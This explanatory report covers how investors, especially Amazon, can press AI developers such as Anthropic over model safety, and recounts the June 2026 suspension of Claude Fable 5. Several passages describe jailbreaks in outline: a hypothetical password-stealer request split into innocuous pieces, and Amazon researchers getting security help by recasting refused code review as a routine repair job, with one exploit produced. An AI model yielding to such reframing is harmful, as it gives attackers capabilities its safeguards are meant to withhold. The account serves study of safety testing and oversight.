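# Investor pressure on AI developers over model safety, and its limits

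## What does an investor in an AI developer own?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Several, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, have paid for that work largely with outside money, much of it from other technology companies that sell them computing power, resell their models or compete with them. These investors have reasons to care whether a model is safe, because a serious failure could reduce the value of their shares and affect customers who use the models they resell.

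Investors can still have very little say over safety. A filing made in the days before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 showed that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, both without voting rights, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon can therefore own about a seventh of Anthropic and have no vote on who directs it or how it makes its models safe. This is mostly a result of ordinary company law.

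### Shares, votes and loans

A share usually gives its owner a claim on part of the company's value and a vote, chiefly on who sits on the board of directors. The owner collects that value through dividends or by selling the share for more than it cost. A company can separate the claim from the vote. Under the Delaware Code, the state law that governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, each share carries one vote unless the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) provides otherwise. The charter may also create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights.

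A non-voting share thus carries the economic rights of a share but no vote in ordinary shareholder decisions. It can still be worth a great deal. Asianet Newsable calculates that each one-dollar move in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion. Even before the listing, Amazon booked a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investment in one quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

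Unequal voting rights have become common, particularly among technology companies whose founders want to raise money from the public without giving up control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all industries the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. In *Colon v. Bumble Inc* (2023), a case about the dating-app company, the Delaware Court of Chancery observed that insiders who can issue non-voting stock can keep control however small their economic stake becomes.

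Minority and controlling shareholders are defined by their votes. A minority shareholder holds less than half of the votes and cannot decide a shareholder vote alone, though it may tip a close one or join with others. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to decide ordinary shareholder votes, whatever its share of the company's value. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), yet they hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters. An investor with only non-voting shares is in a weaker position than an ordinary minority shareholder, because it has no votes to add to a coalition.

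Some investors start with convertible notes instead of shares. A convertible note is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares on terms fixed in advance. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic this way, and Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. At the higher price, $1,000 of notes converts into about 198 shares, which were worth about $16,400 at the $83 a share that investors paid in the listing. Until the lender converts, it is a creditor and normally has no vote. It may not gain one by converting, as when Amazon and Google converted part of their notes into non-voting shares.

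### Who runs the company

Even a shareholder with many votes does not run the business. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who manage it, unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders must approve some major transactions, but the board generally makes business decisions, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Every other American state has an equivalent rule, according to a law casebook on Open Casebook.

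Whether to release a model, how long to test it first and whether to withdraw it after a bad report are all business decisions in this sense. A shareholder who dislikes one of them can seek to replace the people who made it. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove directors, with or without cause. But if the charter gives one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

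The board oversees the officers who run the company, above all the chief executive, and rarely handles daily work itself. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and suitably chosen experts. That protection suits a technical business, since few directors could test a frontier model themselves. It also means that a board is likely to adopt its staff's view of a safety flaw.

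An investor who wants to be closer to these decisions can negotiate for a board seat. The director has a vote, usually one among several, and owes duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders as a whole. A director who carried out the investor's wishes at the company's expense would breach those duties. An investor can also negotiate for a board observer, who may attend meetings and read board papers but may not vote. An observer can learn about safety problems early and ask about them. Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, NDTV Profit reported, citing the company's registration statement.

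### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

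Suppose an Anthropic director votes to delay a profitable model because testers have found a dangerous flaw. In an ordinary company, the director could defend the delay as good for the business in the long run, since a disaster would be expensive. In a public benefit corporation, the director can also cite the people at risk and the company's purpose as reasons in themselves. Axios suggested that the duty to consider these interests could lead some investors to value the stock less.

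The duty gives limited help to investors who want more safety. The statute requires directors to balance the three interests but doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet the duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that looked carefully at a flaw and decided to ship the model anyway would often pass that test. These provisions give members of the public harmed by the model no right to enforce the duty against directors.

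Shareholders can sue over the company's public benefit duty only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The wording refers to shares, not votes, so an owner of non-voting stock would appear to qualify. At least every two years, shareholders also receive a statement on how the company has pursued its public benefit, including the standards the board uses to measure progress. These statements help investors judge a company's general record, but they come far too rarely to help with a newly discovered flaw.

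### Why developers take money from their suppliers

A strategic investor is a company that invests in an AI developer and has another commercial relationship with it, for example as a cloud host, chip supplier, reseller or competitor. A pension fund that buys the same shares mostly wants them to rise in value, while a strategic investor also has interests in its contracts with the developer.

Developers accept such investors mainly because of the cost of computing power. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and according to finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026), it attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing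 power that it had to buy quickly, at prices well above those in long-term contracts. A cloud company that can promise capacity years ahead is therefore an attractive shareholder, whatever its other aims.

Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, NDTV Profit reports, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036, whether or not it uses them. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through its relationships with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop competing models. If a safety problem took a Claude model off the market, Amazon could lose money as a shareholder and reseller but might gain some customers as a competitor. It is hard to predict which interest would outweigh the others.

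Amazon and Google are the main strategic investors in Anthropic. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 with money and computing power, and held about 27% of its for-profit company in October 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. Outside funds invested in xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which is now part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX.

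These pairs are less exclusive than they sound. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI in a funding round that closed by April 2026, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public* reports, and Nvidia committed $30 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia were later among the seven technology companies that together bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside its listing, Khaleej Times reports. An investor with money in two rival developers might press both for the same safety measure, but it might also be reluctant to quarrel with either.

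### From the investor to the model

An investor might ask a developer to change model behaviour, meaning what a model says, does and refuses to do when people or programs use it. For example, a chatbot may refuse to write a program that steals saved passwords from other people's computers. Developers shape this behaviour with safeguards, meaning any measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. In this case, the safeguards might include training the model to refuse such requests, scanning conversations for malicious code with a separate filter, and closing the accounts of people who keep trying.

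The same person then describes the program as a tool for recovering their own lost passwords, asks for it in small pieces, and gets it. This is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A safety fix is a change to the model, its safeguards or its availability that is meant to remove a known safety problem. Here, the developer could train the model on examples of the trick, adjust the filter to catch it, or withdraw the model until one of those works. Withdrawing the model is quick but loses revenue immediately, while retraining takes longer and may not work against the next wording someone tries.

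An investor seeking a fix of this kind by the formal route starts by using its votes, or a director it has chosen, to influence the board. The board sets priorities for the chief executive and can replace a chief executive who ignores them. Management decides how many people work on safety, what they work on first and whether to delay a release for them. Before the model's behaviour changes for users, the safety team must reproduce the flaw, find a remedy and check that the remedy has not made the model refuse harmless requests, such as one from a person who really has lost a password.

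An investor's concern about a model's safety can fail to produce a fix at any stage. An investor with non-voting shares cannot use a vote to influence the board. The board may hear the concern and judge the flaw minor, or management may agree that it is serious and still put a competing release first. Even if everyone in the company wants a fix, the safety team may not know how to make one that lasts. Giving investors more votes would help with the first of these problems, but it would not help the safety team find a lasting fix.

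Strategic investors can also bypass the upper links. A cloud company that hosts a model has engineers who can test it and account managers who routinely speak to the developer's staff. It can take evidence of a flaw directly to the people who can fix it, without waiting for a shareholder meeting. The developer has no duty to obey, but it would be unwise to ignore a company that supplies its computing power and brings in a large part of its sales. Amazon had that sort of standing with Anthropic, but no vote, when it reported a flaw in the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

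## How can an investor press a developer to fix a model?

An investor that wants a flaw fixed can complain to the developer, hold back money, stop reselling the model or report the flaw to the government. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted responses like these into exit, which means leaving an organisation that is getting worse, and voice, which means staying and trying to improve it. A bank customer, for example, uses exit by moving to another bank and voice by complaining to the branch manager.

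For an investor in an AI developer, voice includes voting, advising executives, reporting flaws and criticising the company in public. Exit includes selling the shares and refusing to invest more. A strategic investor can also end its business relationship with the developer by cutting off computing power or removing the model from its cloud.

Hirschman thought that complaints work better when the person making them could plausibly leave. But he also thought that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its most useful critics. An investor that sells its shares over one safety problem likewise gives up much of its influence over how the developer handles the next one.

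### When a threat to withdraw is credible

A threat to withdraw is credible if the developer has reason to think the investor would carry it out, which depends mainly on what withdrawing would cost the investor at that point. Suppose a cloud company resells a flawed model and expects the flaw to cost it $50 million in lost customers and legal claims. Removing the model would cost it $20 million in commissions. Its threat to remove the model is credible because doing so would leave it $30 million better off.

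Now suppose the cloud company also owns shares in the developer, and that news of the removal would reduce their value by $500 million. The company would lose far more by removing the model than by leaving it up, and the developer probably knows this. So a large stake can make an investor's threats harder to believe, even though it gives the investor more reason to care about a flaw.

Even a credible threat to withdraw cloud services may fail. If the fix would cost the developer $100 million in delayed sales, and losing the cloud services would cost it only $40 million, the developer would lose less money by refusing the fix.

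### Votes, board seats and consultation

Voting out directors, filing shareholder resolutions and suing all take months or years, so they are slow ways to deal with a particular flaw. A director the investor has already chosen can raise the flaw sooner, since a board can meet within days.

Some investors have negotiated a right to advise the developer without a vote. The main public evidence on these rights comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by FTC staff, describes the contracts.

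At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff thought these rights might let a cloud company influence its partner, but found that companies had used them to different degrees. Because staff anonymised most of the terms, outsiders can't tell which company holds which right.

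The examples of board influence that staff gave came from OpenAI. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board, but gave up the seat in 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A strategic investor that wants more involvement in a developer's decisions therefore has to consider how regulators will view that involvement, especially if the investor sells competing models.

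Once an investor has the right to be consulted, consultation takes little effort and can happen quickly. The investor can also learn of a risky release while there is still time to object. But the developer can release the model despite the objection.

### Conditions on money not yet paid

An investor has more influence before it pays than after. It can divide an investment into instalments, called tranches, and make each one depend on the developer first meeting a condition. This also makes a threat more credible. If the developer misses a condition, the contract doesn't oblige the investor to pay, so the investor need not decide later to punish the developer.

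Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in financing, which it releases in $5 billion tranches when Anthropic meets specified milestones for computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Anthropic could miss a $5 billion payment by building too slowly, but Mint describes no term that would let Amazon withhold a payment because a model was unsafe.

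Amazon may invest a further $20 billion. Mint calls this an option, while the investor site Webull describes a commitment that depends on commercial milestones. An option would give Amazon more influence, because it could decline to invest for any reason, including a safety concern. Under a commitment, it would have to pay once Anthropic had met the milestones.

Amazon had even less room to withhold money under its first deal with Anthropic. It paid $1.25 billion at once in September 2023, and either company could trigger another $2.75 billion, according to the Macedonian outlet Denar's *„Amazon“ инвестира 4 милијарди долари во конкурентот на „OpenAI“ и „ChatGPT*. If Anthropic could trigger the second payment itself, Amazon could not easily withhold it to press for changes.

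No published condition on these investments concerns safety. When Amazon announced another $4 billion for Anthropic in November 2024, the terms it named covered cloud services, training and chips. The head of its cloud business praised Anthropic's "commitment to responsible development of generative AI", but the announcement didn't make the investment conditional on that commitment. According to Clubic, seven technology companies agreed to invest $26 billion alongside Anthropic's listing, on condition that the listing went ahead. SoftBank made part of its funding for OpenAI conditional on a change in OpenAI's legal structure.

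The FTC staff report does not describe a safety condition either. FTC staff were studying competition and removed many confidential details, so a private clause could exist. The nearest thing the report mentions is OpenAI's promise to hold regular meetings with its stakeholders, partly to improve collaboration on safety and security. OpenAI made the promise when Microsoft gave up its observer's seat, and did not tie any payment to the meetings.

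An investor could set a safety condition, such as releasing a tranche only after an outside laboratory had spent a month trying to jailbreak the developer's newest model and had failed to obtain instructions for a cyberattack. The two companies would have to agree on who ran the test, which answers counted as failures, and what would happen if somebody found a new jailbreak a week after the payment. Computing capacity is much easier to measure, which may be one reason it appears in the contract and safety does not.

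### Supplying computing power

A developer needs computing power to train models and answer its users, so a supplier could in principle do it serious harm within hours by cutting it off. FTC staff found that the partnerships made it hard for developers to leave their suppliers. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, and OpenAI had named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider.

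Moving to another cloud also takes a long time, because developers write software for particular chips, some of which are available only in one company's cloud. FTC staff noted that OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and that changes to its public code suggest the work was still under way 17 months later.

Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon has since grown to at least $110 billion over ten years. If Anthropic used only $90 billion of services, it would still owe Amazon the other $20 billion. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, meaning a serious violation of the contract. A dispute over safety or a better offer from another cloud provider would not release it.

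The same clause may discourage Amazon from withholding capacity it had promised, because Anthropic could argue that this was a material breach and try to cancel the whole agreement. That would put an average of about $11 billion a year in Amazon's sales at risk. Whether Anthropic could cancel would depend on the full contract, which might allow Amazon to suspend service in some circumstances. Neither Mint nor NDTV Profit mentions a right to do so because a model is unsafe.

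Anthropic warned investors in a draft prospectus that its suppliers might reduce, reprice or end its access to computing power, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic also said that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

Anthropic has spread this risk among several suppliers. The draft listed commitments of at least $111.1 billion to Google and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, under terms that run into 2029. At full capacity that would be about $3.1 billion a month, more than three times the average monthly minimum it owes Amazon. CNA described the SpaceXAI agreements, when they were smaller, as largely cancellable with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic has some room to shift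 its spending.

Cutting off computing power is also a poor way to get a flaw fixed. It would interrupt a hospital's use of Claude along with a hacker's, and deprive the safety team of the machines it needs to retrain and test the model. A supplier might do better to offer extra capacity for the repair.

### Selling the model through the investor's cloud

A cloud company can act more narrowly as a distributor by no longer offering one model, limiting it to customers whose identity it has checked, or placing its own filter between the model and the user. Microsoft, for instance, advertises content filtering as part of its service for OpenAI's models. Such a filter can block some harmful answers without changing the model, and a cloud company that already had a working one could install it within days.

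The contract determines whether the developer must agree, and the distribution terms are mostly secret. Anthropic seems to expect its distributors to have some freedom. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity.

The FTC staff found that at least one partnership required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold directly. The developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on that cloud. If the contract also let the cloud company refuse to host a model, the company might be able to delay a release by refusing. Equal treatment could also help spread fixes, since one cloud company told staff that it had sought updates at the same time as the developer's own customers, and those updates could include repairs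 to safeguards.

Anthropic has quickly come to depend on sales through cloud companies. Amazon and Google accounted for 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). With Microsoft included, the share was 48% in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Clubic reports a share of about 44% over the first nine months, so the dependence may have eased a little.

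These companies also collect payments from Anthropic's customers. Reuters found that outside partners were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Anthropic warned that disputes or delays could affect its cash flow.

Even so, no single cloud company could remove Claude from the market. Microsoft's expanded partnership in November 2025 made Claude the only frontier model on all three major clouds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Anthropic also sells access directly. If Amazon withdrew a model, a business could switch to Google's cloud, and so could someone who wanted to use the jailbreak. The withdrawal would protect Amazon's customers and reputation but leave the flaw in place elsewhere.

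### What Amazon would lose

Amazon depends on Anthropic too. Asianet Newsable calculated that, at the price range set before the listing, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $135 billion to $150 billion, or roughly 5% of Amazon's market value. Amazon has built a group of data centres called Rainier to train and run Anthropic's models. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and that over 100,000 customers ran Claude through Bedrock, the Amazon service that offers models from several developers.

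The fees Amazon earns from reselling Claude are small compared with the value of its stake in Anthropic. Reuters estimated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google a combined $351 million in distribution fees in 2025, about 16 cents for each dollar of sales. A 20-cent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $380 million on paper. Amazon could therefore afford to lose the fees on one model for a few weeks, and would worry more about how other investors might react.

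Amazon's computing business might recover more easily. FTC staff read an internal document in which an unnamed cloud company said it could resell or use the infrastructure built for its AI partner if the partner failed to pay. With computing power in short supply, Amazon could probably find other buyers for much of Anthropic's capacity, though perhaps not on equally good terms.

If Amazon threatened to end its whole relationship with Anthropic over an ordinary jailbreak, the threat would be hard to believe, because both companies would lose so much. Amazon could more credibly threaten to stop offering one model on Bedrock until Anthropic fixed it. Amazon might accept much larger losses if it thought the flaw could cause a disaster, since a disaster would damage its shares and its cloud business anyway.

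### Testing the model and reporting flaws

An investor can press for a fix most easily by finding the flaw and showing the developer how it works. In some partnerships, the cloud company had a right to test the developer's core technology. At least one let employees work inside the other company's teams, and developers met regularly with their cloud partners to solve technical problems.

These contacts allow a report to reach the right engineers within hours. A good report includes the exact wording of the jailbreak, how often it works and the harmful answer it produces, so the safety team can reproduce the flaw and test a fix. None of the other channels provides this information, so an investor that threatens to withhold money would still need to explain what it wanted fixed.

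The developer still has to agree that the flaw matters. It may distrust a report from an investor that sells competing models, because a delay would help that investor. FTC staff quoted one cloud company as saying that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. The investor can reduce this distrust by providing detailed evidence that others can reproduce and by being willing to test its own models in the same way.

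### Selling the stake or declining to invest

Selling shares requires only a buyer. A shareholder in a listed company can sell a small holding in seconds, while an investor as large as Amazon would need much longer to avoid driving down the price. The sale does not take money from the developer, because one investor is paying another. It may still hurt the developer if a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares.

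Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no vote while Amazon owns them but can become ordinary voting shares when it sells, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*. Selling them could therefore give a vote to a buyer who might care less about safety than Amazon does.

An investor can hurt a developer more by declining to join a new funding round, if the developer needs cash and cannot raise it elsewhere. Anthropic had other sources of cash in 2026. It raised $65 billion in May, and Amazon was not among the seven companies that bought shares alongside the listing. That sale went ahead without Amazon, though there is no sign that Amazon stayed out in protest.

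Neither form of exit cancels Anthropic's cloud contract. Amazon could sell all its Anthropic shares and still be one of the company's largest suppliers, with the same engineers and the same opportunities to report a flaw. It would have less money at stake in Anthropic's success, which could make its threats as a distributor more credible.

### Going to the public or the government

An investor can also take a complaint outside the company, as Amazon did when it reported the flaw in Claude Fable 5 to the US government in June 2026. The investor does not need the developer's permission, although a confidentiality agreement may limit what it can disclose. A public warning can reach customers the same day. Officials may take longer to examine the evidence, but they can affect the model everywhere it is sold if they have the legal power or can persuade the developer to cooperate.

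A strategic investor that has no vote and controls only part of the developer's distribution could therefore go to the government, but it would give up control of the result. Officials might demand a broader withdrawal than the investor wanted, or apply the same rules to the investor's own models. The developer may also lose trust in the investor and stop sharing information with it. Publishing the details of a jailbreak is also dangerous, because people can use the jailbreak before the developer has a fix.

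The costs and speeds in this table are estimates for a large strategic investor, and individual contracts could change them.

| Channel | Who must agree | Likely speed | What it can change | Cost to the investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | Enough shareholders, or a majority of directors | Days for a board, months for a shareholder vote | Directors, management and priorities | Negotiating for votes or a seat, legal duties and possible competition scrutiny |
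| Information and consultation | The developer, when it signs the contract | Hours to weeks | What the investor knows and can advise | Low |
| Conditions on unpaid money | Both companies, before payment | Set by the date of the next payment | Anything the contract can define and measure | A less attractive offer, or a lost investment |
| Computing power | The supplier, within its contract | Hours to cut off, months to replace | Whether the developer can train and run models | Very high, with a risk of breach |
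| Distribution through the cloud | The cloud company, within its contract | Hours to days | Access and filters on that cloud | Lost fees and customers, and possibly a lower share price |
| Testing and reporting | The developer, before it makes a fix | Hours to report, days or longer to fix | A particular flaw or safeguard | Mostly staff time |
| Selling shares | A buyer | Seconds for a small holding, much longer for a large one | Who owns the developer, and perhaps its share price | A lower sale price and less influence |
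| Declining the next round | Nobody else | Set by the developer's need for cash | How much money the developer can raise | A missed investment |
| Going to the public or government | Nobody to speak, officials to act | Hours for publicity, days or longer for official action | Availability of the model everywhere | Lost trust, a possible fall in share value and no control of the result |

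## What happened when Amazon found a flaw in Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive told the US government about it. Anthropic switched the model off for every customer that Friday night and restored it on 1 July with one new safeguard. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's public statements, but the accounts of the phone calls come almost entirely from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

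### The model and its safeguards

Fable 5 grew out of Mythos, a model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before hackers had anything similar. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon was one of the programme's 12 launch partners. Amazon therefore had about two months to learn what Mythos could do before Fable 5 came out.

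In June Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Since the two differed only in their safeguards, a jailbreak that defeated enough of them would give any Fable 5 customer Mythos 5's abilities.

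Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model's reply if the request or the answer looks dangerous. It set them to block many harmless requests too, which it calls a safety margin. For example, a student who asked Fable 5 to look for security holes in her own website might get a refusal. If she tricked the classifier into allowing the request, she would have found a jailbreak but might gain nothing dangerous from it.

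Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to help with a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic warned at the launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks, because no developer knows how to make a model completely resistant to them.

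Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced Fable 5 on its Bedrock service within minutes of the model's release, according to the security research firm Securosis. Amazon told customers that the model came with "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use". Two days later, Amazon's chief executive told the government how the company's researchers had bypassed those safeguards.

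### From Amazon's test to the shutdown

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing the new model, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The best public description of the researchers' work comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes for paying outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic privately gave her the researchers' paper and asked for her opinion.

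In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems when asked directly, but it helped when the researchers presented the work as an ordinary repair job. They then turned its answers by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

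A script for testing a security fix often tries the attack and checks that it fails. If someone runs the same script against an unpatched program, the attack may succeed. This overlap between defence and attack is the main reason experts and officials could disagree about whether the paper described a serious failure.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned the jailbreak, and the officials encouraged him to raise it with Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, according to two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to him that day and said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers.

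Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report about a threat to national security. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and both could be true if Jassy first raised the problem in passing and Amazon sent the evidence later. Anthropic has publicly confirmed that the government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' report, but nobody has confirmed the details of Jassy's calls on the record.

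An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time in which the government cited a national security threat, without further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. On that account, the deadline passed at 2.30 p.m., nearly three hours before the formal order. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead links the 90-minute deadline to the order itself.

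Anthropic received the order from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5.21 p.m. It was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying goods or technology to foreigners, and it required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign customers living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

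Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone at about 10 p.m. Lutnick seems to have intended this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

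### The competing accounts

The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, gave the administration's version on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, "Dario refused" (New Kerala, 2026), and the administration then issued the order "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware also reported his post.

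| Account | The flaw | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | A serious jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Named, on X |
| Anthropic | A narrow technique that exposed minor flaws other models could also find | The government gave only verbal evidence and recalled the model without a fair process | Named, in company statements |
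| Person close to Anthropic | A relatively simple technique | Anthropic did not refuse to resolve the problem | Unnamed, in Axios |
| Amazon | No public details | Governments often seek its counsel on security risks | Company spokesperson |
| Katie Moussouris | Normal defensive work | The government overreacted | Named, after reading the paper at Anthropic's request |
| Other companies | Unknown | At least five contacted senior officials | Unnamed, in Axios |

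The two sides may disagree partly about what counts as a refusal. Both say that Anthropic argued the flaw was minor, and Anthropic did not take the model down until the order arrived. But it could hardly have trained, checked and installed a new classifier within 90 minutes. If officials set that deadline, they were in practice asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it could have refused that while still being willing to fix the flaw.

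Anthropic's Friday night statement gives Sacks some support, since the company defended its existing safeguards and did not announce a fix. A person familiar with the administration's thinking went further and claimed in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic's opening position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. The person close to Anthropic denied this in the same article. Without a record of the calls, outsiders can't tell whether Amodei offered to repair the flaw on a longer timetable.

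The two sides also dispute whether the government had agreed to the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. A source close to the company had earlier said only that Anthropic notified the government several times and heard no objection. Officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour an executive order of 2 June on the security of advanced AI, but The Decoder reports that the review process under that order did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out.

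Amazon's statement doesn't make clear whether the company or the government made the first approach. A spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and declined to discuss details. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was answering a question from one of its large customers. But Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the flaw himself, on a call about another subject.

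Reports that other companies complained are harder to assess. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon complained on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them. One person told Reuters that Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. These companies might have found the same jailbreak, found others, or only heard about Amazon's. The flaw would look much more serious if five companies had found it independently than if they were all repeating one report.

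### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the technique's results. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. An attacker who used the jailbreak on those examples would have gained nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

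Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but Moussouris reached a similar view after reading the paper. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Her review is not entirely independent, since Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper. However, she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Other security experts signed an open letter against the export controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that they had not read the paper.

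The comparison with other models does not fully answer the government's concern. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which suit a test because the researchers can check the answers. Easy examples can show that a safeguard failed, but not how much the model could help with harder ones. The government would still have reason to ask whether the same bypass works on those.

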